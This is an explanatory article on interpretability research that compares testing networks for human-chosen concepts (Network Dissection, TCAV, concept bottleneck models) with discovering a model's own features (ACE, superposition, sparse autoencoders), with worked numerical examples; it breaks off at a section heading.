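# Should interpretability look for human concepts in AI models or recover the models' own?

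## What does it mean to explain a network in human concepts or in its own?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Developers design the training procedure, which adjusts a network's internal numbers until it performs well, but they do not decide what those numbers come to represent. To find out, researchers can pick a human concept, such as stripes or deception, and test the network for it, or they can look for recurring patterns inside the network and then work out what the patterns mean. The choice matters because a network may sort its inputs differently from the people who built it, and a test for a human category can only confirm or reject that category.

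### A layer with three neurons

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before and passes new numbers on. In an invented image classifier, one layer has only three neurons, which are computing units that each output a single number. For a photo of a zebra, they output 3, 1 and 4. The list (3, 1, 4) is the layer's activation for that photo, and it is also a point in three-dimensional space. Layers in real networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the space has as many dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

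A direction is a fixed set of weights for combining the coordinates of an activation into one score. With the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), the score is 0.6 times the first neuron's output, plus 0 times the second's, plus 0.8 times the third's. The zebra scores 5.0, a striped shirt with the activation (5, 0, 2) scores 4.6, and a brown horse with the activation (1, 5, 0) scores 0.6. On these photos the direction separates striped things from plain ones, although it doesn't correspond to any single neuron. In practice a researcher would find it by collecting many striped and plain photos and training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations.

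An intervention changes the activation while the network runs. Subtracting five times the direction from the zebra's activation leaves (0, 1, 0), which scores zero. The researcher then runs the remaining layers. If the classifier now outputs "horse", its later layers probably relied on whatever information the direction carried. A large enough change in any direction might also disrupt the classifier, so a careful researcher repeats the test with random directions of the same length.

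### Two aims

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts and need not have a natural human description. Such a concept groups some inputs together and separates them from others. A human concept is one that people already have and can state. A model concept is a distinction that a network represents stably and uses in its computation, whether or not people share it.

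"Striped" is a human concept, but it is less clear whether it is also a model concept of the three-neuron classifier. Suppose a photo of a chessboard has the activation (4, 2, 3) and scores 4.8 on the same direction. The classifier may then be grouping images by sharp, repeated contrast, with stripes as the most common example in the researcher's collection. If so, a researcher who only wanted to know whether the network represents stripes can still say that it approximately does, along this direction. But one who wanted to know which distinction the network draws would be wrong to conclude that it separates striped images from the rest.

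Interpretability developed around human users, so it was natural for the field to look for human concepts. It had a yearly workshop from 2016, and the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) record the first one, in New York. The 2017 announcement, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, listed the psychology of human concept learning among its topics and gave doctors, judges and business executives as examples of people who needed explanations. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) was titled "Interpretable to Whom?"

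Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, also defined interpretability for a human audience, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Their reason was practical. People cannot write down everything they want from a system, or list every situation in which it might fail, so they ask for its reasons and check those instead. The most direct test of an explanation, on this view, is whether it helps real users at a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim were responding to a lack of agreement in the field about what "interpretability" meant. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, likewise complained that both supporters and critics of interpretability argued without settling on a definition. Under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, a perfectly accurate account of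 a network is not an interpretation if no person can follow it.

Network Dissection and TCAV, the leading concept-based methods of those years, therefore took their concepts from people. In supervised concept methods like these, people choose a concept and provide examples of it, and the method tests whether the network represents or uses that concept.

Looking for whatever the network has learned is just as old. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, though no one had trained the networks to mark these things. Researchers now use algorithms for this search, most prominently sparse autoencoders. This approach, called unsupervised feature discovery, uses no concept labels. Each pattern it returns, usually a direction, is called a feature and is a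 candidate for a model concept. Even here, what counts as a feature can depend on what humans can interpret. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts without a human description, but a page later they reserve the word "feature" for representations of human-interpretable concepts, and they call the study of the rest underexplored.

### Two overlapping circles

Been Kim, who co-wrote the 2017 definition, later drew the diagram that most of this debate refers to. Kim described the representations of humans and machines as two partly overlapping spaces in a 2022 keynote, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the diagram. One circle, H, holds human concepts and the other, M, holds machine concepts. The overlap, H∩M, contains the concepts they share, H−M those only humans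 have, and M−H those only the machine has.

Kim's standard example for M−H is move 37, which baffled commentators when the Go program AlphaGo played it in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move is suggestive but weak evidence. Hewitt and colleagues write only that AlphaGo may have had a general concept behind it, and nobody has yet found one. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues point out that superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, new reasoning over familiar knowledge, or knowledge that people do not have. A surprising move could come from any of these.

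Kim's better reason for taking M−H seriously was that ignoring it had gone badly. In a talk the following year, *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Kim said that the field, including Kim's own work, had proceeded as if M and H were the same. One popular family of methods highlights the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier. In 2018 Kim and colleagues randomised the weights of a trained network, which destroyed what it had learned. The highlighted images were virtually indistinguishable from those from before, so people had been finding sense in pictures that hardly depended on the network's learning.

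Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would reveal differences in almost any concept that humans and models apparently share. They cite the "sentiment neuron", a single neuron in a 2017 OpenAI language model whose output correlated reasonably well with people's sentiment labels for sentences. They would rather write its concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. The chessboard that scores like a zebra is a small example of the same problem.

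If they are right, the size of each region depends on how close a match has to be. Requiring a perfect match leaves the overlap nearly empty and fills M−H with concepts almost identical to familiar ones, while accepting a rough match removes much of M−H. The diagram doesn't specify how close the match must be, and Hewitt and colleagues assume that human and machine concepts differ. They do respond to the view that larger models will converge on human concepts by themselves, arguing that models which surpass people at a task are likely to widen the gap, because people by definition do not yet know how to do what such models do. That is plausible for Go but much less obvious for a language model that learns mostly from human writing.

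M and H also mean different things in different works. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses M for the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately interpret. H is a subset of M here, so neither includes human concepts that the model lacks.

### No word, no training, no hope

To say that a model has a concept people lack can mean very different things.

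A model's concept may be one that people can understand but have no word for. Russian speakers must distinguish lighter blue, *goluboy*, from darker blue, *siniy*. English uses "blue" for both, but the phrase "light blue" is enough to explain the distinction to an English speaker. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a stranger case, a pattern that makes words far apart in a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. Nobody has ever needed that concept, but one sentence describes it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even if the description is long and clumsy, so their case for new words rests largely on what concise words make easier.

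A concept may instead take effort to learn. Kim compares such concepts to the Korean *jeong*, an affection between liking and love that only grows with time. An outsider can memorise that definition quickly and still need considerable experience of Korean life to use the word correctly. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts of this kind in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters became better at finding the program's moves after studying examples, and Schut and colleagues concluded that people do not yet have this knowledge but can learn it.

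The strongest claim is that people could never understand some model concepts, however long they studied them. Pierucci and colleagues describe hypothetical structures that spread across many layers and that researchers could identify only by their stable internal relations and their effects on the output. They call a model's distinction a "xeno-representation" if it has no adequate human counterpart. They apply the term very broadly, listing the spelling pattern, which they agree people can describe completely, in the same table as the structures that no one could put into words. Finding a xeno-representation therefore wouldn't by itself show that anything in a model is beyond human understanding.

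These claims also need different evidence. To show that a concept lacks only a word, a researcher can write a description and check whether other people can use it to predict which inputs will score high. To show that people can learn a concept, the researcher can train them and test them on fresh examples. No comparable experiment exists for showing that people could never grasp a concept, since a failure to learn may only reflect bad teaching or too little time. Kim said in the 2023 talk that none of the grandmasters learned some of the chess concepts. But the grandmasters saw only the program's moves, with no explanation, so those concepts might still be learnable, or even easy to describe.

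### Locating a representation and saying what it means

Researchers can locate a representation without knowing what it represents, and Pierucci and colleagues base their proposal on this difference. By their standard, researchers have located a representation once they can specify how to find it, reproduce its pattern of activity and intervene on it with stable effects. They can then refer to it by coordinates or a serial number. Interpreting it means saying in human terms which distinction it encodes.

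Philosophers of mind have a similar pair of terms, which the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* recommends to interpretability researchers. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. In the three-neuron classifier, the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is the vehicle. Its content might be stripes or repeated contrast, and every measurement of the direction remains correct even if we don't know which. The essay also explains that the literature can be hard to follow because researchers have used "feature" both for things inside a network, such as a direction, and for things in its input, such as a dog's snout. Using the word only for the pattern inside the network avoids this confusion.

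Because of this separation, researchers can start looking for a model's concepts before anyone has words for them, but they still need the words. A researcher who has only located the direction knows just how the photos already tried scored on it. If she also knows that the direction stands for repeated contrast, she can predict the score of a chessboard, a piano keyboard or a picket fence.

### Why use matters

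Pierucci and colleagues observe that any set of activations defines a property: membership in that set. Nearly all such sets are arbitrary, and if each counted as a concept, the question of which concepts a network has would have no interesting answer. Pierucci and colleagues therefore require a representation to track some regularity across contexts and to play a reproducible role in the network's computation.

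A probe cannot establish the second part of that requirement. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between information that an outside observer could decode from an activation and information that later computations use. It also notes that language models can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across several disciplines, adds that information that never reaches the rest of the system plays no role in behaviour and so cannot help explain it.

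*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found evidence for this in an image model that counts objects. The model divides a picture into patches, each with its own activation, and gathers information from them in a separate summary position. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the patches that contained objects, but altering those patches did not change the model's answer. The model had probably stopped passing information from the patches to the summary by then, so the count was still readable but no longer used. In the middle layers, the object patches did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A researcher who relied on the probe would have wrongly concluded that the model used the count in the final-layer patches, and would have overlooked the middle-layer patches that affected its answer.

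*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The study took a probe that detects whether a statement is true and broke it down into features with a sparse autoencoder. It then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing an equal number that matched only the probe flipped it in 6%, and removing a random set flipped it in 1%. So most of the features that made the probe work had little effect on the model's output, though they had more than random features did.

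A system always uses information for some task, which complicates the criterion. The philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 that a system represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property and the system uses that information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the definition to a task makes claims about representation much less general. The objection also matters in practice, because an intervention that changes nothing shows only that the model did not need the pattern for the inputs and task in the experiment. The model may still use the pattern for a task that nobody has tested.

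## How did the methods of 2017–2019 test for concepts people had chosen, and what could they miss?

In 2017 two groups published methods for finding human concepts inside an already trained image network. Network Dissection compares every neuron with a long list of concepts, while TCAV tests whether one concept chosen by the user affects a particular prediction. The concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, is trained from the start to compute its answers through human concepts. The results of all three methods depend on the concepts and examples that people supply.

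### Matching neurons to a list

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) began by merging five existing datasets of annotated images into one, called Broden. Its 1,197 concepts cover scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours, and each corresponds to an English word. Most annotations mark the exact pixels where a concept appears, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" at once.

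The method applies to convolutional networks, in which a neuron repeats the same calculation at many positions across an image. Its outputs for one image form a coarse grid called an activation map, with higher numbers where the neuron responds more strongly. The researchers run all of Broden's images through the network and set a threshold for each neuron that only the top 0.5% of its outputs exceed. They then enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.

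A neuron's score for a concept is the number of pixels that both the neuron and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked, with both counts totaled over all the images. Suppose a neuron marked 1,000 pixels, the annotators marked 1,500 as "lamp", and 400 of these pixels were marked by both. Then 2,100 pixels were marked in total, so the score is 400/2,100, or about 0.19. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label of the one with the highest score.

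This cutoff is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their pixels. But a neuron with a low score can still be a good detector, because the threshold keeps only its strongest responses, which may cover a small part of each object. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined a neuron that scored only 0.09 for "airplane". On a separate set of photos, its output alone distinguished aircraft from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

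In a conference talk also titled *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported results for AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, 81 matched objects. These 81 neurons covered only 40 different objects, because several often matched the same one. The matches were striking because the training images were labelled only with scenes, never with objects. The 2020 follow-up used a larger network and a longer list of concepts, and found that the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The matches also depended on the network's task. A network trained to colour in grey photos had almost no neurons that detected colours.

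Bau and colleagues also checked the labels with people, who saw 15 images with a neuron's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. People could agree on their own description for 194 of AlexNet's 256 last-layer neurons. For these, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the labels people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe many of the simple patterns there.

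### Rotating the axes

With 1,197 concepts to try and a low cutoff, perhaps any direction in activation space would match one of them. Earlier research had suggested that single neurons were no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In a layer with three neurons, a rotation replaces each neuron's output with a fixed mixture of all three. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and continue exactly as before.

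After a random rotation, the layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed that the rotation did not make the layer less useful. They retrained the later layers on both versions and reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

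So training had made individual neurons much more recognisable, and the long list of concepts does not fully explain the matches. Arbitrary directions matched only about a fifth as many concepts, which gives a rough idea of how many matches the method produces by luck. The experiment also shows that Network Dissection can miss concepts. The rotated layer contained the same information and supported the same classifications, yet the method found far fewer concepts in it. A low count can therefore mean that a network spreads its concepts over several neurons, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify such groups.

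A matching neuron might also play no part in the network's answers. The 2017 papers left this mostly open, and Bau and colleagues tested it in 2020 by setting neurons to zero. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important neurons, it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy across all 365 kinds of scene barely changed. Results for the other scenes were similar. This is good evidence that the network used these neurons, but weaker evidence that it used the concepts in their labels, since removing a "snow" neuron has the same effect whether the neuron represents snow or any bright, smooth surface.

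### TCAV: testing one concept at a time

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for people who already have a question about a network, such as whether stripes matter when it recognises zebras. The user collects photos of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a second set of random photos, then runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier, a simple kind of probe, learns to separate the two groups. The concept vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped photos. Unlike Network Dissection, TCAV can therefore find a concept that a network spreads over many neurons.

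The method then measures how quickly the network's score for "zebra" changes as an activation moves slightly along the concept vector. This rate, called a directional derivative, is the sum over all neurons of each neuron's weight in the vector multiplied by the rate at which the zebra score changes with that neuron's output.

In the earlier three-neuron classifier, the vector for stripes is (0.6, 0, 0.8). For one zebra photo, the zebra score rises by 2 for each unit increase in the first neuron's output, falls by 1 for the second and rises by 1 for the third. The derivative is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so a small move towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely. For another photo, the three rates are −1, 3 and 0.5. The derivative is then −0.6 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the same move makes "zebra" slightly less likely.

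The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive derivative. If 8 of 10 photos have one, the score is 0.8. The size of the derivatives doesn't affect the score, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo would score 1.0.

A linear classifier will produce a vector for any set of photos, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs reliably from 0.5. If four runs for "striped" give 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, they average 0.8 and vary little, so the t-value is about 7.3, which is high enough to pass even with so few runs. If four runs for "dotted" give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, they average 0.5, so the researcher discards the concept despite the first run's score of 0.9.

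Similarly, in a test with real zebras, "dotted" received a high score in one layer of GoogLeNet, a widely used image network, but the significance test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" consistently ranked as the most important. TCAV also linked the colour red to fire engines and, more worryingly, the concept "female" to aprons.

People already expect stripes to matter for zebras, so a method that merely reproduced their expectations would give the same result. A better test needs a network whose workings are already known. Kim and colleagues wrote captions such as "cab" or "cucumber" on photos and trained four networks, each on a set with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched what this test showed. When 50 people looked at maps of the supposedly important pixels,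 they identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

The medical example is more useful because TCAV's results sometimes conflicted with the expert's judgment. The network graded photos of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For level 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. But for level 1, a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a high score, which may help explain why the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the network to give these aneurysms less importance at level 1.

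### Making a network use human concepts

TCAV gives that doctor no way to make the correction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) proposed a kind of network that allows it. One layer has exactly one neuron for each chosen concept, and training pushes each neuron towards the annotators' value for its concept. The network computes its output from these neurons alone. A radiologist who sees that the network has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change the value for that concept, and the network then recalculates its diagnosis.

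Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two halves of such a network. In independent training, the first half learns to predict the concepts from images, and the second learns to predict the answer from the annotators' concept values. Sequential training is the same, except that the second half learns from the first half's predictions, including its mistakes. In joint training, both halves learn together, and the network minimises its error on the answer plus λ times its error on the concepts, where the developer chooses λ. A small λ lets the network adjust the concepts if that improves the answer.

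They tried this on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts for grading arthritis, and on photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the X-rays, the jointly trained model had a typical error of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. On the birds, it misidentified 19.9% of photos, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network and about 24% for the other two kinds of training. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

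Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect the same concepts in the study's ordinary networks. The probes were wrong about 9% of the bird concepts, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. The ordinary network recognised species better, although the birdwatchers' concepts were harder to find in it. It may have represented those concepts in a form that a linear probe detects poorly, or relied partly on other distinctions.

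### What else the concept neurons carried

A neuron labelled "bone spur" and trained to predict bone spurs can still carry other information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by training X-ray models with only one concept each. If the neuron carried only its concept, such a model should do no better than a predictor given the radiologists' true value for that concept. With joint training, the models did much better, with errors between 0.44 and 0.50 across the ten concepts, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors given the true values. The single neuron was evidently carrying other evidence about arthritis. Independent training did not have this effect, because the second half of the network had learned only from the true values.

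Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as how much the network's graded scores, such as 0.73 for "bone spur", reduce uncertainty about the final answer for someone who already knows whether each concept is present.

Leakage can occur even when the first half of the network is trained without the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The correct answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", which could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores distinguished them with 69% accuracy instead of the expected 50%. The scores still varied with the shape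 of each digit, so they contained some information about which digit it was.

The problem is worse when the model has no neuron for a concept the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues built an artificial task in which the answer depended equally on three independent concepts, and gave a jointly trained model neurons for only two of them. The true values of two concepts would not have been enough to solve the task, but the model solved it almost perfectly because each of the two neurons had also taken on information about the third. Neither adding a spare neuron for the missing concept nor removing correlations between the neurons reliably fixed this.

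Most researchers concluded that leakage was a defect to eliminate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disputes this in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, arguing that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and that a network with an incomplete list needs leakage to be accurate. With only 22 bird concepts, a model without leakage identified 48% of species correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabelled neurons reached 73%, predicted the 22 concepts about equally well and improved more when people corrected it. This required penalising the network during training for wrong answers given after someone had set all the concepts to their true values. Without that penalty, some models with leakage hardly improved when people corrected them.

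Espinosa Zarlenga makes a convincing case for leakage in a tool that has to be accurate and easy to correct. But the extra 25 percentage points come from the 500 neurons that nobody has described, which is a problem for someone who wants to know how the network recognises birds. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the human concepts only partly explain such a model, but considers a partial explanation still useful.

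### Concepts that are not on the list

Network Dissection can only return labels from its list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a neuron that detects the corner of a room, which has no entry in Broden. A neuron for the legs of wooden stools might also go unnoticed, since it would overlap too little with "chair". Some cues are familiar only to specialists. Few people would have thought to list flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that cover the flap mechanism, but in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found a feature in an aircraft classifier that responded mainly to them.

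TCAV has the same limitation, because a user has to think of a concept before testing it. High scores for ten chosen concepts don't rule out a bigger influence from an eleventh. Pierucci and colleagues add that methods based on human labels are especially efficient at finding concepts that humans and models share. The many successes of these methods are therefore weak evidence of how much lies outside that overlap.

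Adding entries to the list helps only with concepts that somebody can name. From 2019 some researchers avoided the list by grouping image fragments automatically, and sparse autoencoders now work without one too. But these methods can also miss concepts. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on an image model and labelled the features automatically. The labels included 96% of Broden's concepts but missed 27% and 45% of the concepts in two longer lists related to the training images. Each feature received only its best label, so some of the missing concepts may have been a feature's second-best match. Even so, a user looking for a particular concept cannot count on finding a feature for it, so Kulkarni and colleagues replaced the least useful features with concepts that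 users had chosen.

### Near matches

A label can also be only nearly right. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk", while people who looked at the same images wrote "horizontal lines". It labelled another "chequered" where people saw windows. The *Network Dissection* project page lists neuron 759 of GoogLeNet under "airplane" with a score of 0.144, well above the cutoff. According to the 2017 paper, this neuron responds to both jets and white ellipsoids, so "airplane" may just be the closest label in Broden for a pale, rounded shape.

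Choosing the highest-scoring concept makes such differences easy to overlook. A neuron that responded to both cats and cars would get only one of the two labels. The label can also depend on the threshold for counting a response. Zhou and colleagues show two neurons that match paintings and horses when only their strongest responses count, but the best label for both is the colour brown when the threshold is looser.

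An advantage of these methods is that further observations can contradict the claim that a network detects a chosen concept. If a neuron detects aircraft, it should respond to aircraft in new photos and ignore white eggs. The neuron that Bau and colleagues tested on separate photos in 2020 did fairly well. Another, which they had matched to windows in a network that generates kitchen scenes, stayed inactive for some images that clearly contained windows. TCAV has a version designed for this problem, in which the user compares stripes with dots and meshes instead of with random photos. The resulting vector has to capture something specific to stripes. A user who suspects that the network responds to any sharp contrast could add chessboards to the comparison, but the user has to think of that alternative first.

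### Information that the network does not use

A probe can read information that a network no longer uses, as in the object-counting model. Koh and colleagues had already raised this in 2020 as a general problem with interpreting ordinary networks after training. They argue that even if a probe shows that a network registers a narrow joint space, it is hard to test whether that affects the diagnosis, because nobody knows how to change the activation to alter only that concept.

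The probe may also have learned the concept by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe identifies nouns and verbs from a language model's activations. The researchers give each word in the vocabulary a fixed, arbitrary tag and train a second probe of the same kind to predict the tags, which it can do only by memorising words. Selectivity is the original probe's accuracy minus the second probe's. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with more layers often did well on both tasks, and that simple linear probes were more selective.

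TCAV gets its concept vectors from linear classifiers, but even these can overfit. With thousands of neurons and only 30 striped photos and 30 random ones, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of photos. TCAV therefore needs its significance test, and it also helps to check the classifier on photos that weren't used to train it.

Control tasks test what the probe has learned, but they don't show that the network uses the information. TCAV does better on this than a plain probe because its derivative measures an effect on the prediction. But Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown and black hair, often have similar vectors. Moving towards one then also means moving partly towards the other, so their effects can't be separated using the score alone. In a concept bottleneck model, changing a concept's neuron changes what the rest of the network receives, but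 because of leakage it may also remove other information.

For some questions, knowing that the information is present is enough. For example, a hospital that wants to share activations without revealing patients' sex has to worry about any probe that can detect sex, whether or not the diagnosis depends on it.

### Different examples, different answers

Methods like TCAV define a concept only through examples, which can share properties the user never intended. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from photos of the category "CEO" and used it to rank pictures of stripes, the top three pictures showed pinstripes. The vector apparently reflected suits and ties, which could happen if most of the photos showed people wearing them. Kim and colleagues suggest using such rankings to find biases in the example photos.

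The significance test does not detect this problem, because it replaces the random photos in each run but keeps the same examples of the concept. If every striped photo happened to show an animal on grass, the vector could mix stripes with grass, and the score might still be almost identical in all 500 runs. A consistent score is evidence that the examples share something that affects the prediction, but that could be the grass rather than the stripes.

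Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, explained the same networks with different sets of annotated images and got substantially different explanations. They also found that many of the concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network had relied on them.

A user can repeat the test with a second, independently collected set of examples, and a result that holds for both sets is more trustworthy. People can also inspect the examples, which is an advantage over defining a concept with a vague word. Two doctors who disagree about whether a network relies on a certain kind of aneurysm can compare the photos they used, and may discover that they meant different things by the term. For a specific question like theirs, it may not matter that the network groups images differently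 than they do, as long as the score reliably shows whether that kind of aneurysm affects the network's diagnosis.

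## How does unsupervised feature discovery work?

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that collects candidate concepts from images so that TCAV's users don't have to choose them. ACE's last step is to run TCAV on these candidates. Been Kim co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced TCAV.

### Concepts from image fragments

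ACE explains one category at a time. For police vans, it cuts each of 50 photos at three scales, into 15 large fragments, 50 medium ones and 80 small ones. It runs every fragment through the network and clusters those with similar activations. Then it drops the fragments furthest from each cluster's centre, along with clusters that come from only a few photos. Each remaining cluster serves as a set of examples for TCAV, so nobody has to collect pictures of tyres or police logos by hand.

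Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 of the training photos and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user might never have thought to test for jerseys.

But people still judged whether ACE had succeeded. Ghorbani and colleagues wanted concepts that people would find meaningful and coherent, so they asked 30 participants to pick the odd one out among six fragments. The participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. If the network represented a cluster as one thing but people found it incoherent, the cluster would have failed both tests.

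Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that the few incoherent clusters may be errors, or may contain things that are similar to the network but not to people. They also found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, and could not say whether the network distinguishes them. So ACE doesn't start from a list of human concepts, but it still uses a human standard for what counts as a good concept.

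ACE also assigns each fragment to exactly one cluster. A fragment that shows a striped cushion on grass has a single activation, which may carry information about both stripes and grass. To separate them, a method has to split the activation into parts.

### Three features in two neurons

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to inputs people regard as unrelated. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so no single label fits it.

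The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they knew in advance which features it contained.

A layer with two neurons can store three features by giving them evenly spaced directions of length 1, such as (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. The activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, so it is (1, 0) when only A is present. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for A, but it also gives −0.5 for B and C, although they are absent. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero,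 removes them and leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0.

If A and B are present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). A and B then score 0.5 each and C scores −1, so the network recovers the right two features at half strength. If all three are present, their directions sum to (0, 0) and the network recovers nothing.

Whether this arrangement is better than ignoring C depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 if A and B get a neuron each and C is ignored. If each feature is present in half of inputs, overlapping has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.50. Superposition therefore reduces error when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. It also produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature. In this example, B and C each change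 the output of both neurons.

Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to store five features of unequal importance in two neurons. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Real layers have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes crowding with a table of the overlaps between every pair of directions. The unwanted overlaps grow as a network packs more features into the same space.

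Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and other researchers have since challenged the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues also considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but objected that a network for predicting protein structures might learn a chemical pattern that nobody understands at first. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Unlike the 2017 definition of interpretability, this definition doesn't mention people.

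### Decomposing an activation

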